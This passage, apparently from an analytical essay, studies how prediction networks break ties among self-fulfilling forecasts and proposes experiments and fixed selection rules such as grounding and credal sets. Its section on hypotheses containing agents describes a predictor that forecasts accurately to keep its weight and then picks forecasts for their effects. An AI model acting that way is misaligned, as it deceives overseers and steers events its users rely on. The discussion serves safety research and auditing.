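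These figures also assume that the ties are independent. If the ties came in 100 groups of ten and the network settled every tie in a group the same way, the standard deviation would be 50, and a count of 550 would be unremarkable. An auditor also has to know which questions were ties, what the other accurate forecast would have been, and which company to look for. The company matters because someone who checked a thousand possible beneficiaries would expect about one to show a lean this large by chance.

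A lean that survives all these checks may still not come from a preference. With evenly spread starting forecasts, retraining alone takes 60% of banks to 0.1, so an even split is the wrong benchmark there. Repeated retraining can also amplify a very slight difference between two forecasts. Suppose a forecast of A comes true 99% of the time and a forecast of B always does. If a learner forecasts each outcome as often as it appeared in the last round of records, 1% of the remaining A forecasts turn into B in every round. About half of the original A forecasts remain after 69 rounds, and about 5% after 300. An auditor who saw only the final forecasts could easily mistake this for a strong preference for B.

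### Hypotheses that contain agents

Some writers on AI safety have proposed a stronger version of the worry, in which something with real aims makes the choice. They start from an idealised predictor that weighs many hypotheses about the source of its data by how simple they are and how well they have predicted so far. Some of these hypotheses may contain an agent, meaning something that selects its outputs to achieve a goal. Such an agent could predict accurately to keep its weight up, and later give a forecast for the sake of its effects. If that forecast turned out wrong, the agent would lose weight, but perhaps too late to undo the damage. If several forecasts would each come true if given, the one the agent chose would come true, and the agent might even gain weight.

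A simplicity prior might not penalize such hypotheses much, even though an agent needs everything a plain predictor needs, plus a goal and a way of pursuing it. Short laws of physics may describe a whole universe, including any intelligent beings that arise in it, without extra description for the beings. Suppose some of these beings simulated a world like ours in order to influence predictors. The hypothesis that the data come from their simulation would then consist of some simple laws and a specification of where in that universe to find the data. The ordinary hypothesis also consists of laws and a location, so the two could be of similar length.

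An example suggests how much depends on that length. Suppose an agent's hypothesis agrees with a plain one on every past record, but gives a probability of 0.9 at banks where the plain one gives 0.1. If it takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the plain hypothesis's weight when the first tie arises. Suppose also that the predictor picks a hypothesis at random by weight and announces its forecast, and that neither hypothesis accounts for the announcement's influence. Almost every time, the predictor announces 0.1 and no run follows, which cuts the agent's odds by a factor of nine. In this example the feedback helps the agent, on average, only if it already has more than half the weight. An agent starting from a millionth would therefore do best to agree with the plain hypothesis until a tie came up that was worth losing weight over, and even then the predictor would be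 very unlikely to pick it.

The argument also assumes that trained networks resemble this idealised predictor. A real network has a fixed size and limited time for each answer, so it could not simulate a universe to find out what its inhabitants want, though it might conceivably learn a shortcut that gave the same answers. The agent would also have to realise that its outputs reached a real audience and work out which ties mattered. Agents in different hypotheses might want opposite outcomes, so their influence could largely cancel out.

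A consistent lean could also arise from a network's picture of itself, with no agent involved. A network might learn from old newspapers that the newspaper's forecasts tend to be gloomy. To predict what will happen at a bank, it then uses a rough model in which the newspaper prints the gloomiest forecast that would come true if printed. Readers' reactions would make that forecast accurate, so the network reports it. The forecast comes true and adds another gloomy forecast to the records, which supports the rough model. The same process would also sustain a cheerful lean.

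In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend a predictor design called Scientist AI against the worry about hidden agents. Its training would never reward a predictor for the effects of its deployed forecasts. They consider harms that would need many coordinated errors, and argue that predictors that make such errors are rare among all those with a given training loss. They prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a fraction. This limit is useful only if that factor is small, which they argue for but do not prove.

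This reply does not carry over easily to a network that breaks its own ties, because a network can favour one accurate forecast over another without making any errors that would need coordinating. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and separate software makes the choice using criteria that people can audit. For an ordinary network, the claim that dangerous patterns are rare has to rest on counting patterns of choices. Of all the ways to settle a thousand ties, only about one in 1,100 favours a given side 550 times or more. But a bias towards settling many ties by one short rule may well produce one of those lopsided patterns.

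### Whether a tie-breaker amounts to a goal

A preference that only breaks ties is much weaker than a goal in the ordinary sense. Someone with a goal will give something up for it and look for other ways to reach it. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the result accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the match. He would be giving up the match for his forecast, and he can affect the result through his play as well as through the forecast. If 0.3 is the only accurate forecast, a predictor whose preference only breaks ties outputs 0.3, whatever outcome it favours, and makes no other attempt to change the result. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that the influence of forecasts on events does not by itself give a predictor any reason to pursue hidden goals.

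How reassuring this is depends partly on how often ties occur. A preference can have little effect if the network breaks only one tie a year. But if whole industries consult the network about prices and investment, it might break thousands, many of them about connected events, and a consistent preference could then have much of the effect of a goal.

It also depends on how strictly accuracy comes first. No network can predict its readers' reactions exactly, so it can put accuracy first only up to some tolerance, and even a small tolerance lets it influence outcomes. At the bank, suppose the network announces 0.15 where 0.1 would have been accurate. The true probability of a run rises from 0.1 to about 0.125, so the forecast is wrong by 2.5 percentage points. The quadratic rule penalizes this error by only 0.0013, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the effect on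 depositors grows roughly in proportion to the change in the forecast. A network whose preference was worth slightly more than a thousandth of a point in score could therefore influence readers a little on every question they react to, whether or not several forecasts tied for accuracy.

Ordinary checks can catch this kind of shading. If the network announced 15% for each of a thousand such banks, about 12.5% of them would suffer runs. That gap is around 2.4 standard deviations, and it would become clearer with more banks. A preference that acts only at exact ties leaves no such gap, however many banks are checked.

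### Telling a tie-breaker from a goal

The most direct test is to put the favoured outcome in conflict with accuracy. Suppose a network consistently announces 0.9 at banks where 0.1 and 0.9 tie. An experimenter could ask it about a similar bank where only half the depositors react, so that the only accurate forecast is near 0.25. A network that favours 0.9 only to break ties would announce about 0.25, whereas one with the goal of causing runs would announce more and accept the worse score. The experimenter could also give the network another way to affect the same bank, such as answering questions about interest rates, and let depositors read the answers. If those answers became less accurate in ways that made a run more likely, the choice of 0.9 would no longer look like a tie-breaker.

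Neither test shows whether a pure tie-breaker has a preference or merely follows its starting point. An experimenter could find out by changing the starting estimate while keeping the readers' reactions the same. With no forecast, Heitzig's founder has a 0.4 chance of success, which is below the unstable forecast of 0.8, so retraining ends at 0.1. Suppose a second founder has a 0.85 chance before any announcement, and investors who react in the same way. A network that follows its starting point would announce 0.1 to the first founder and 0.9 to the second, while one that favoured success would announce 0.9 to both. The comparison needs readers who react alike, which an experimenter can arrange in a simulation but will rarely find outside one.

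Bengio and colleagues suggest a test for questions with a natural mirror image. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the forecast whenever the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. They assume that nothing known in advance favours one forecast over its mirror image. A predictor with no preference about the result must then treat left and right alike, so its forecasts at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 1. A predictor that wanted the marker to reach position 5 would forecast 3/4 at both positions.

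The steering can be very effective. If the network forecasts 0.75 everywhere to the left of 5, 0.25 everywhere to the right and 0.5 at 5 itself, the marker will in the long run spend about 93% of its time within two steps of 5. With a forecast of 0.5 everywhere, the chance of finding it there after a thousand steps is only about 6%. This fits Bengio and colleagues' account of what intention looks like from outside, in which a system reliably produces an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never reach. Here aimless behaviour does sometimes put the marker near 5, so a single observation would prove little, but repeated observations would soon show whether the marker was being steered.

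A network can fail the mirror test without having a goal. One that announced 0.6 everywhere would treat left and right differently, but the marker would drift to the right without end. Evidence of a target would be a lean that reverses when the marker passes it. The test can also miss a target. A network that always steered towards position 0 would pass, because that pull is its own mirror image. Few real questions have a clean symmetry, since a bank that fails is not the mirror image of one that survives. Bengio and colleagues say that the general property is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone.

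## Whether the choice can be predicted from one network to the next

Observing which self-fulfilling forecasts one network chooses may never show why it chooses them. Comparing its choices with those of a second network trained on the same data gives more evidence, because the explanations predict different rates of agreement. Both networks could have the same hidden preference if the training data instilled it, but only one might have it if it arose by chance.

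The second network can differ from the first in its random seed, its architecture or its data. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) explains that it sets the starting weights, and may also set the order of the training examples and which units the software randomly switches off during training. Developers have no intuitive reason to expect one seed to beat another, so they usually try several and keep the network that does best on held-out data. If those data include no cases with several self-fulfilling forecasts, this practice doesn't test which forecast a network chooses in such cases.

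### Networks that differ only in their seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on data like the training data. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard model describes the disease by its transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and a forecaster can estimate only that difference from the case counts.

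For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, but about 1.5% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Later case counts would show which forecasts were wrong in this example, but at a bank with several self-fulfilling forecasts, later records would match whichever one the network gave.

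D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs, and to 51% of a set showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

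In a medical example closer to forecasting, the same team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that neither had seen.

Seeds can also change biases that affect many answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained a language network from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting networks had nearly the same accuracy, but the correlation between the gender they associated with each job and the real share of women in it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A tendency to favour one side across thousands of ties could vary with the seed in the same way.

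These networks date from 2020 and were small by current standards, but researchers are still studying the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to the usual sources of error in medical imaging and uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence a researcher then needs to claim that one method beats another.

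None of these networks had to choose between equally accurate forecasts, and the seed matters more in some of those choices than in others. Suppose a network's starting estimate is the chance of a bank run it would give if nobody were going to read the forecast. If that estimate is above 0.6, the network ends at a forecast of 0.9, and otherwise it ends at 0.1. Suppose also that starting estimates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points. At a bank where they centre on 0.3, every network ends at 0.1. At a bank where they centre on 0.57, about 16% of the networks end at 0.9. If the banks' average estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two networks would choose differently at about 3.4% of the banks. Almost every network can therefore make the same choice even if training did not optimise that choice.

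### A different architecture on the same data

The simplicity view predicts that changing the architecture can change the choice, because the architecture largely sets which functions are simple for a network. *Neural Redshift*, by Damien Teney and colleagues, tested this with training images that each showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. The correct answer, a number between 0 and 1, rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could learn to use either cue. The researchers then randomised one cue at a time to find out which the network had used.

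The networks differed only in their activation function and a constant that multiplied its input. Those whose untrained versions computed simple functions relied on colour, the easier cue. Those with a moderate leaning towards complexity did best at reading the digit. So a network's design influenced which cue it used, even though the design didn't affect how well either cue fitted the training data.

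Several common components affect whether a network is biased towards simple or complex functions. Teney and colleagues found that ReLUs (activation functions that replace negative inputs with zero) bias networks towards simple functions at any depth and any size of weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, makes the bias less sensitive to the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, bias networks strongly towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, biases them towards complex ones. The number of units in a layer makes no difference. The researchers also started training from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simplicity. Training did not end at a complex solution, so in that experiment at least, the architecture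 mattered more than the starting weights.

For *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and a partly different team had an algorithm design an activation function for each task. For image classification, the resulting functions were close to the standard ones. For tables of data, the best level of complexity differed from one dataset to the next. The designed functions could also steer a network towards one image feature or another. Developers who build forecasters from financial tables could therefore have good reasons to choose architectures with different biases, and their networks might then choose differently among the same self-fulfilling forecasts.

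Some evidence also suggests that architecture matters little. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when several features each predicted the right answer perfectly, networks from three architecture families relied only on the simplest one. The networks did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled that feature, but performed just as well when they scrambled all the others. The pattern held across several training algorithms and activation functions.

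The two sets of results are consistent if the size of the gap in simplicity matters. When one option is far simpler, most designs favour it, and when the gap is small, the design can decide the choice. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are about as close in simplicity as two options can be, because their log-odds are −2.2 and 2.2 and a network needs weights of the same size to reach either. If simplicity decides between them at all, it probably does so through the rest of the network's computation, which may well vary with the design.

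### Errors that AI forecasters share

Large language models from different companies seem to agree more than these experiments would suggest. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with answers known by the time of the test. Each model saw the same prompt and gave one probability for each question. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and compared the errors of each pair of models.

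| Pair | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, about 27% of the total. The average correlation stayed at 0.78. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three systems amount to a single oracle with some noise.

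The numbers support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because both errors in a pair depend on the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick 0.3 or 0.7 at random as the chance of heads for each of many fair coin tosses, their forecasts are uncorrelated. But their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86, because both are negative when the coin lands heads and positive when it lands tails. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from yes-or-no events of the same kind.

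The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared lean. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by about 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. They still might not break a tie in the same way. Suppose that the bank has a 50% chance of a run without a forecast, and that each model's average lean applies. The starting estimates are then about 0.62, 0.57 and 0.64. If the choice follows the starting estimate, GPT-4o and Gemini start above the unstable forecast of 0.6 and end at 0.9, while Claude starts below it and ends at 0.1. If the newspaper asks instead whether the bank will survive, the unstable forecast is 0.4, so all three models start above it and end at a 0.9 chance of survival. The change of wording alone would switch GPT-4o and Gemini from forecasting a run to forecasting survival.

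Other studies measure agreement in ways that avoid the problem of the shared outcome. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) evaluated more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, today's leading systems may agree on more ties than the older models in these studies.

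Models may agree for reasons other than their architecture. Spiro suggests three possible causes, which his study cannot separate. The models learned from much of the same public text, their developers trained them further on people's ratings of their answers, and they are all transformers, the standard design for language models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) attribute the agreement to the training on ratings, at least for language models that trade on prediction markets.

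Spiro also found some evidence that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus already erred in much the same direction as the models in each subject area, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because the correlation is based on only five subject areas.

If models agree because they share training data, their agreement fits the arbitrary view as well as the simplicity view. Networks trained on the same gloomy coverage of a bank would start from similar estimates, and retraining would lead them all to the same forecast. Separating the two explanations would require training the same architecture on different data and different architectures on the same data. Comparing commercial models doesn't do this, because they differ in both data and architecture at once.

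### Drawing out a model's prior

A network's prior might predict how it breaks a tie. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to measure GPT-4's priors with the chains of learners that Griffiths had studied in theory. Each learner was GPT-4 answering a fresh prompt, so the weights never changed.

In one task, the prompt gave the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. A program divided the answer by 100, used that as the coin's chance of heads, simulated ten new tosses and put the number of heads into the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In the coin task, most chains ended with a chance of heads close to 0 or 1, much like those of human participants in earlier experiments.

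In the coin task, every forecast is self-fulfilling, because the coin's chance of heads becomes whatever the model last announced (f(p) = p for every p). The end point of a chain therefore shows how the model chooses among them when it sees the results of its own forecasts.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, repeated the task with six models and doubted that the end points reveal a prior. A model that copies the share of heads it has just seen will also end at 0 or 1, with odds set by the starting share. Someone who assumed the model was sampling from its beliefs would conclude that it expects coins to be completely biased, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior". They recommend starting chains from different values, because if the end points change, the model is probably following the data it has seen.

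| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At 0 or 1, in proportions set by the starting value |
| GPT-4o | Almost always at 1 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | The reverse of GPT-4o, with a tendency to avoid 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around 0.5, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Mostly at the low end, whatever the start |

Several language models given the same self-fulfilling task settled in different places, and only GPT-4o mini clearly behaved as expected if the choice were arbitrary. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so a run of tails could not trap a chain, while a run of heads still could. Avoiding that one rare answer determined where nearly every chain ended, and someone who saw only the end points might have suspected a preference for heads.

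The models agreed on a second task, in which the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how long he would live. The program then drew his next age at random between 1 and the model's answer, and all the models settled on similar distributions of lifespans. They had presumably all learned from their training text how long people live, but they could not have learned from it whether an imaginary coin was fair. If this explains the agreement, different networks should break ties the same way where general knowledge gives them a common starting point, as with a well-known bank in a well-documented crisis, and differently where it does not.

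The evidence is limited to two tasks and six models from 2024, and prompts are a poor substitute for retraining. There is better evidence that a shared bias can lead freshly trained networks to the same outcome. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes experiments by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks, each generation learning from the last. The networks learned words for quantities, such as "most" or "at least three". The first generation's words had random meanings, but the learners' bias outweighed this random start, and over time the words came to have the regular kind of meaning that individual networks found easier to learn.

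### The nearest experiments

A direct test would train many networks in a world with several self-fulfilling forecasts that score equally well, and record which one each network gave. I found no such experiment. Góis and colleagues trained networks in a cooperation game with several accurate forecasts, but almost every starting forecast in that game leads to universal defection, so it is a weak test of whether two seeds would choose differently.

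Researchers who study repeated retraining have had little reason to ask whether one network's choice predicts another's. Most of their theorems, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey shows, give conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point. For instance, *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that the data respond weakly enough to the forecast that only one stable point exists. Depositors at the newspaper's bank react too strongly to meet this condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers stronger reactions, under which a single stable model may not exist or may take an impractical amount of computation to find.

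The closest experimental evidence comes from games. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and many pairs of strategies are equally good solutions. Two solving methods, CFR+ and R-NaD, reliably reached different solutions of the same game. On a scale that identifies the solution reached, R-NaD settled at 0.218, the most random solution available, and CFR+ at about 0.275. Running CFR+ for 200,000 steps instead of 2,000 moved it slightly further from R-NaD's solution, although its strategy kept improving. The seed had no effect because neither method uses random numbers, but changing the strategy used as the starting reference changed the solution. These methods fill in tables of numbers and are not neural networks, but the result shows that a choice among equally good solutions can be fully predictable from the update rule and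 the starting point.

There is also a theoretical argument that the choice should be partly predictable in neural networks. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) considers a bank that uses a network with a single hidden unit to predict the profit on a loan, then either lends to everyone or pays to lend to only two kinds of applicant. Restricting lending can be self-confirming, meaning it is the bank's best policy given beliefs that fit the data it then sees. But many settings of the weights fit those data equally well, and once the theory accounts for how much room there is for settings that fit almost as well, lending to everyone is the only policy that can last. The amount of room depends on the network's design and the data, so the same policy should win whatever the seed. The argument still needs testing in networks of realistic size.

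### An experiment that would decide

The bank's reaction function would suit a direct test because its fixed points are known and the outer two score equally. But a forecast of 0.3 misses the true probability by only about 5 points, so a slightly inaccurate network might not settle on any fixed point. Replacing the factor of 1.5 in the formula with 4 would help, because it raises that error to about 14 points and keeps the fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

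The experimenter would train each network on many simulated banks, each with only one fixed point. For each bank, the network would receive the chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast and the value of f at, say, eleven forecasts from 0 to 1. It would give a forecast p, the simulation would produce a run with probability f(p), and training would move the forecast towards the outcome. The networks would then learn to account for how readers respond to their forecasts without ever having to choose among several fixed points. The experimenter would keep only the networks that learned the task well, and these would all earn the same score.

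The test would then use banks with several accurate forecasts. A network that announced a forecast far from every fixed point would count as not having chosen. Any other network's forecast would show its choice directly.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), a study of groups of learning agents, is a useful model for handling seeds. For each of 25 seeds, every version of the algorithm started from the same weights, so differences in the results could not come from the initial weights. Networks with different architectures can't share starting weights, but they can share the data and its order. If networks split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the share choosing 0.9 would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with 25 seeds and 5 with 100, so 100 seeds for each architecture would be a reasonable minimum.

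The experimenter would also train every architecture twice, once on ordinary records and once on records from crisis years. If the choice of forecast shifted in the same way across all architectures when the data changed, shared data would be the better explanation of their agreement.

The table lists each view's predictions. Unless a row gives other values, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.3.

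| Change in the test | Starting estimate decides | Simplest forecast wins | Pull towards predictable outcomes | Hidden preference for runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 0.1 each time | Same forecast if one is clearly simpler, otherwise a split | 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.6 | 0.9 in every network with the preference |
| New architecture, same data | 0.1 unless the starting estimate moves past 0.6 | May change with the architecture's bias | 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.6 | 0.9 if the data instilled the preference |
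| Chance without a forecast raised to 0.85 | Switches to 0.9 | No change | No change | Stays at 0.9 |
| Question asks if the bank will survive | 0.9 for survival, so the same event as before | Same number as before, so the opposite event | 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.4 | 0.1 for survival |
| Accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, chance without a forecast 0.45 | 0.5 | Probably 0.5, which has log-odds of zero | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.9 |

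Together, the rows separate all four views, though no single row does. Raising the chance of a run to 0.85 is the most informative change, because only the first view predicts that the forecast will switch. The simplicity column assumes that the bias acts on the forecast itself. If the bias instead favours a short procedure that starts from the network's ordinary estimate and corrects it, the results would match the first column, and no test of the forecasts alone could distinguish the two views.

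The third column describes a network that gives only accurate forecasts and, among those, prefers the better-scoring ones. A full score maximiser would usually announce a forecast that is not a fixed point, so the accuracy check would remove it. The experimenter should therefore test the discarded networks too. With the factor of 4 in the formula, a forecast slightly above 0.1 makes a run less likely than a forecast of 0.1 does. Under the quadratic rule, a score maximiser would announce about 0.14, which leaves the chance of a run at about 8%. A cluster of forecasts near 0.14 would suggest score maximising.

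An experiment on this scale needs small networks, and the results might not carry over to large language models, which cost too much to train from scratch a hundred times. A cheaper version could use existing models and the chains that Cui and Yu studied. Each prompt would give the number of banks out of a hundred that suffered runs after the last forecast and ask for a new one, and the program would draw the next outcomes from the bank's reaction function instead of a coin. Starting chains above and below 0.6 in several models would show whether each model's forecasts depend on the starting point or return to the same value. This would test how a trained model revises its forecasts in response to prompts, not how further training would change it.

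## Replacing the learned choice with a rule fixed in advance

Developers could use experiments like these to learn which forecast a network tends to choose, and perhaps why. Another option is to replace the network's choice with a rule that people write down before anyone asks a question. Heitzig wants such a rule because a network could learn to influence events through the way it chooses among forecasts. A fixed rule would also make it less important to know whether accident, simplicity or a preference determines the network's choice. Most of the proposed rules depend on the baseline, which is the chance of the event when nobody publishes a forecast.

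### A stand-in for the network's own forecast

Rubi and Johannes describe a method called grounding, which cuts the loop between a forecast and the event it influences. Wherever the network's picture of the future contains its own forecast, the network substitutes a draw from a fixed prior or the output of a simpler predictor. It then works out the chance of the event once. There is only one answer because the network no longer has to solve an equation in which the forecast depends on itself.

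For the newspaper's bank, a network given r as its stand-in forecast reports f(r). If the stand-in is a probability distribution over forecasts, the network reports the average of f over that distribution.

| Stand-in for the network's forecast | Grounded forecast | True chance of a run once published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the baseline | 0.246 | 0.195 |
| Any number from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.489 | 0.462 |
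| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 0.9, the newspaper's usual forecast in the past | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The first three forecasts are not self-fulfilling. At this bank a grounded forecast is always within 5.4 points of the true probability, which a reader might tolerate. Rubi and Johannes regard grounded forecasts as imperfect predictions about the real world. Heitzig more harshly criticizes the related practice of asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer, because that premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer. A grounded forecast has a milder version of the same fault, since it describes depositors who have read the stand-in.

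The table also shows that a person could obtain any forecast between about 0.08 and 0.95 by choosing the prior, so it matters who chooses it. Rubi and Johannes leave open which prior or simpler predictor to use. They think that specifying one could be easy, but they see a danger if the network controls the choice. The baseline seems the best candidate because it is a fact about the bank that nobody has to invent. The newspaper's past forecasts are probably the worst, because past gloomy forecasts would then lead to new ones.

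The baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, is hard to measure once people rely on forecasts. Rubi and Johannes discuss hiding a small random share of forecasts until the outcomes are known and training only on those cases. This is slow and expensive. They also expect that users would rephrase their unanswered questions, and that the network's other forecasts on the subject would then influence the hidden cases.

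Grounding each network separately doesn't guarantee that the forecasts people read are free of the loop, because one network's forecast may depend on how people respond to another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that ignores its own influence but takes into account that people will read the other company's forecast. Each oracle then predicts what follows from the other's answer, and both can settle only on fixed points. In a chain of such oracles, each adds one more round of revision. At the bank, a chain of six that started from 0.3 would end at about 0.105, nearly the forecast that repeated retraining would have reached.

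### The economists' preference for simple expectations

Economists have faced the same problem since the 1960s. In a rational-expectations model, people's expectations are correct on average once they act on them, and often several sets of expectations meet this condition. In 1983 Bennett McCallum proposed a rule for choosing among them, now known as the minimal-state-variable criterion. Modelers using it keep the solution that depends on the fewest variables, so that dropping any of them would leave no solution.

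Suppose a share pays £5 a year and investors want a return of 5%. Today's price is then next year's expected price plus £5, divided by 1.05. A constant price of £100 satisfies this. So does a price of £110 today, £110.50 next year and £111.03 the year after, because each buyer expects the next to pay enough. McCallum's criterion selects the constant price because the second path needs an extra variable, the size of the bubble, which nothing about the company determines.

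The main objection is that people may not hold the simplest expectations. If enough investors believe in the bubble, it will last as long as they believe in it, even if economists prefer a rule that excludes it. This objection matters most to an economist who wants to describe a market, and less to a trusted forecaster, whose announcement gives readers a common expectation. But the forecaster would still need a reason to prefer the simple solution, and the number of variables depends on how someone writes the model, much as description length depends on the language.

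The criterion alone cannot choose among the bank forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because all three are single numbers that depend on the same facts. McCallum's further rule for solutions that use the same variables does help. It keeps the solution that still makes sense when an influence shrinks to zero. Suppose a quantity equals 0.8 times its expected next value plus 0.3 times its last value. People could correctly expect it to be either 0.5 or 0.75 times its last value each period. As the 0.3 shrinks to zero, the last value stops mattering, so its multiplier should also shrink to zero. The 0.5 does, but the 0.75 grows to 1.25, so the rule keeps the solution that starts at 0.5.

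A developer could do the same with the share of depositors who react to the newspaper. If nobody reacts and the baseline is 0.3, the only accurate forecast is 0.3. As the share rises, the accurate forecast falls smoothly to about 0.25 when half of the depositors react, about 0.17 when four-fifths do, and 0.1 when all do. From a baseline of 0.7, the same procedure ends at 0.9. This fixed rule gives a single self-fulfilling forecast, but repeated retraining from the baseline would have reached the same one.

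### Announcing a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that, instead of picking one forecast, the oracle announce a credal set, a set of probabilities it treats as admissible, such as "between 0.1 and 0.3". The difficulty is deciding what makes a set accurate once people have read it.

Let f(C) be the true chance of a run after the newspaper announces the set C. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets this condition but gives depositors no information. The set containing only 0.1 also meets it, and so does the set containing only 0.9. These two sets have no member in common, so no accurate set is contained in all the others. The oracle therefore has no smallest set to announce by default and would still have to choose.

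Heitzig's stronger condition takes account of what readers may do with a set. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.3" might settle on 0.2, or on "between 0.1 and 0.15", and act on that. The announcement should hold up whichever part of it people adopt. It should also not include values that no such reading would bring about. In symbols,

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

so C has to be exactly the set of probabilities that could result from people acting on some part of C. One of those parts is the empty set, which Heitzig reads as the oracle declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

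The right-hand side defines an operator F, which turns one set into another by collecting the reactions to all of its parts. F is order-preserving because if C lies inside D, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) lies inside F(D). A set that meets the condition is a fixed point of F. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an order-preserving operator on a collection like this one has a smallest fixed point, which is the set the oracle announces.

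In well-behaved cases the oracle can find the set by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. Each stage contains the one before. Each stage also lies inside every fixed point of F, because the empty set does and F preserves order, so the set the stages approach cannot be larger than any fixed point. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the process stops immediately with a single number, the ordinary forecast.

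The theorem does not require f to be continuous, which gives sets an advantage over single numbers. In the example of the bank whose regulator steps in at a published probability of 0.5, no single number is an accurate forecast. The set containing 0.1 and 0.8 is accurate, because every way of reading it leads to one of those two values.

### The range for the newspaper's bank

Sets found in this way can be awkward to report. In Heitzig's startup example, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered isolated points above that, up to the baseline of 0.4. For yes-or-no questions, Heitzig therefore suggests allowing only intervals, so that at each stage the oracle fills the gaps between the reactions it has collected.

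The smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the stable fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly querying an ordinary oracle. This holds if the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if announcing a range provokes no reaction outside those that the individual numbers in it would provoke.

The bank's reaction function very nearly meets the first condition. It falls by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point between forecasts of 0 and about 0.007, and rises everywhere else. The dip doesn't affect the argument, which needs only the part of the curve inside the ranges in question, and these are far from the dip. The second condition requires an assumption, because the function doesn't cover announcements of ranges. The condition holds if depositors react to the middle of a range or to its highest number.

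| Stage | Baseline 0.3 | Baseline 0.7 |
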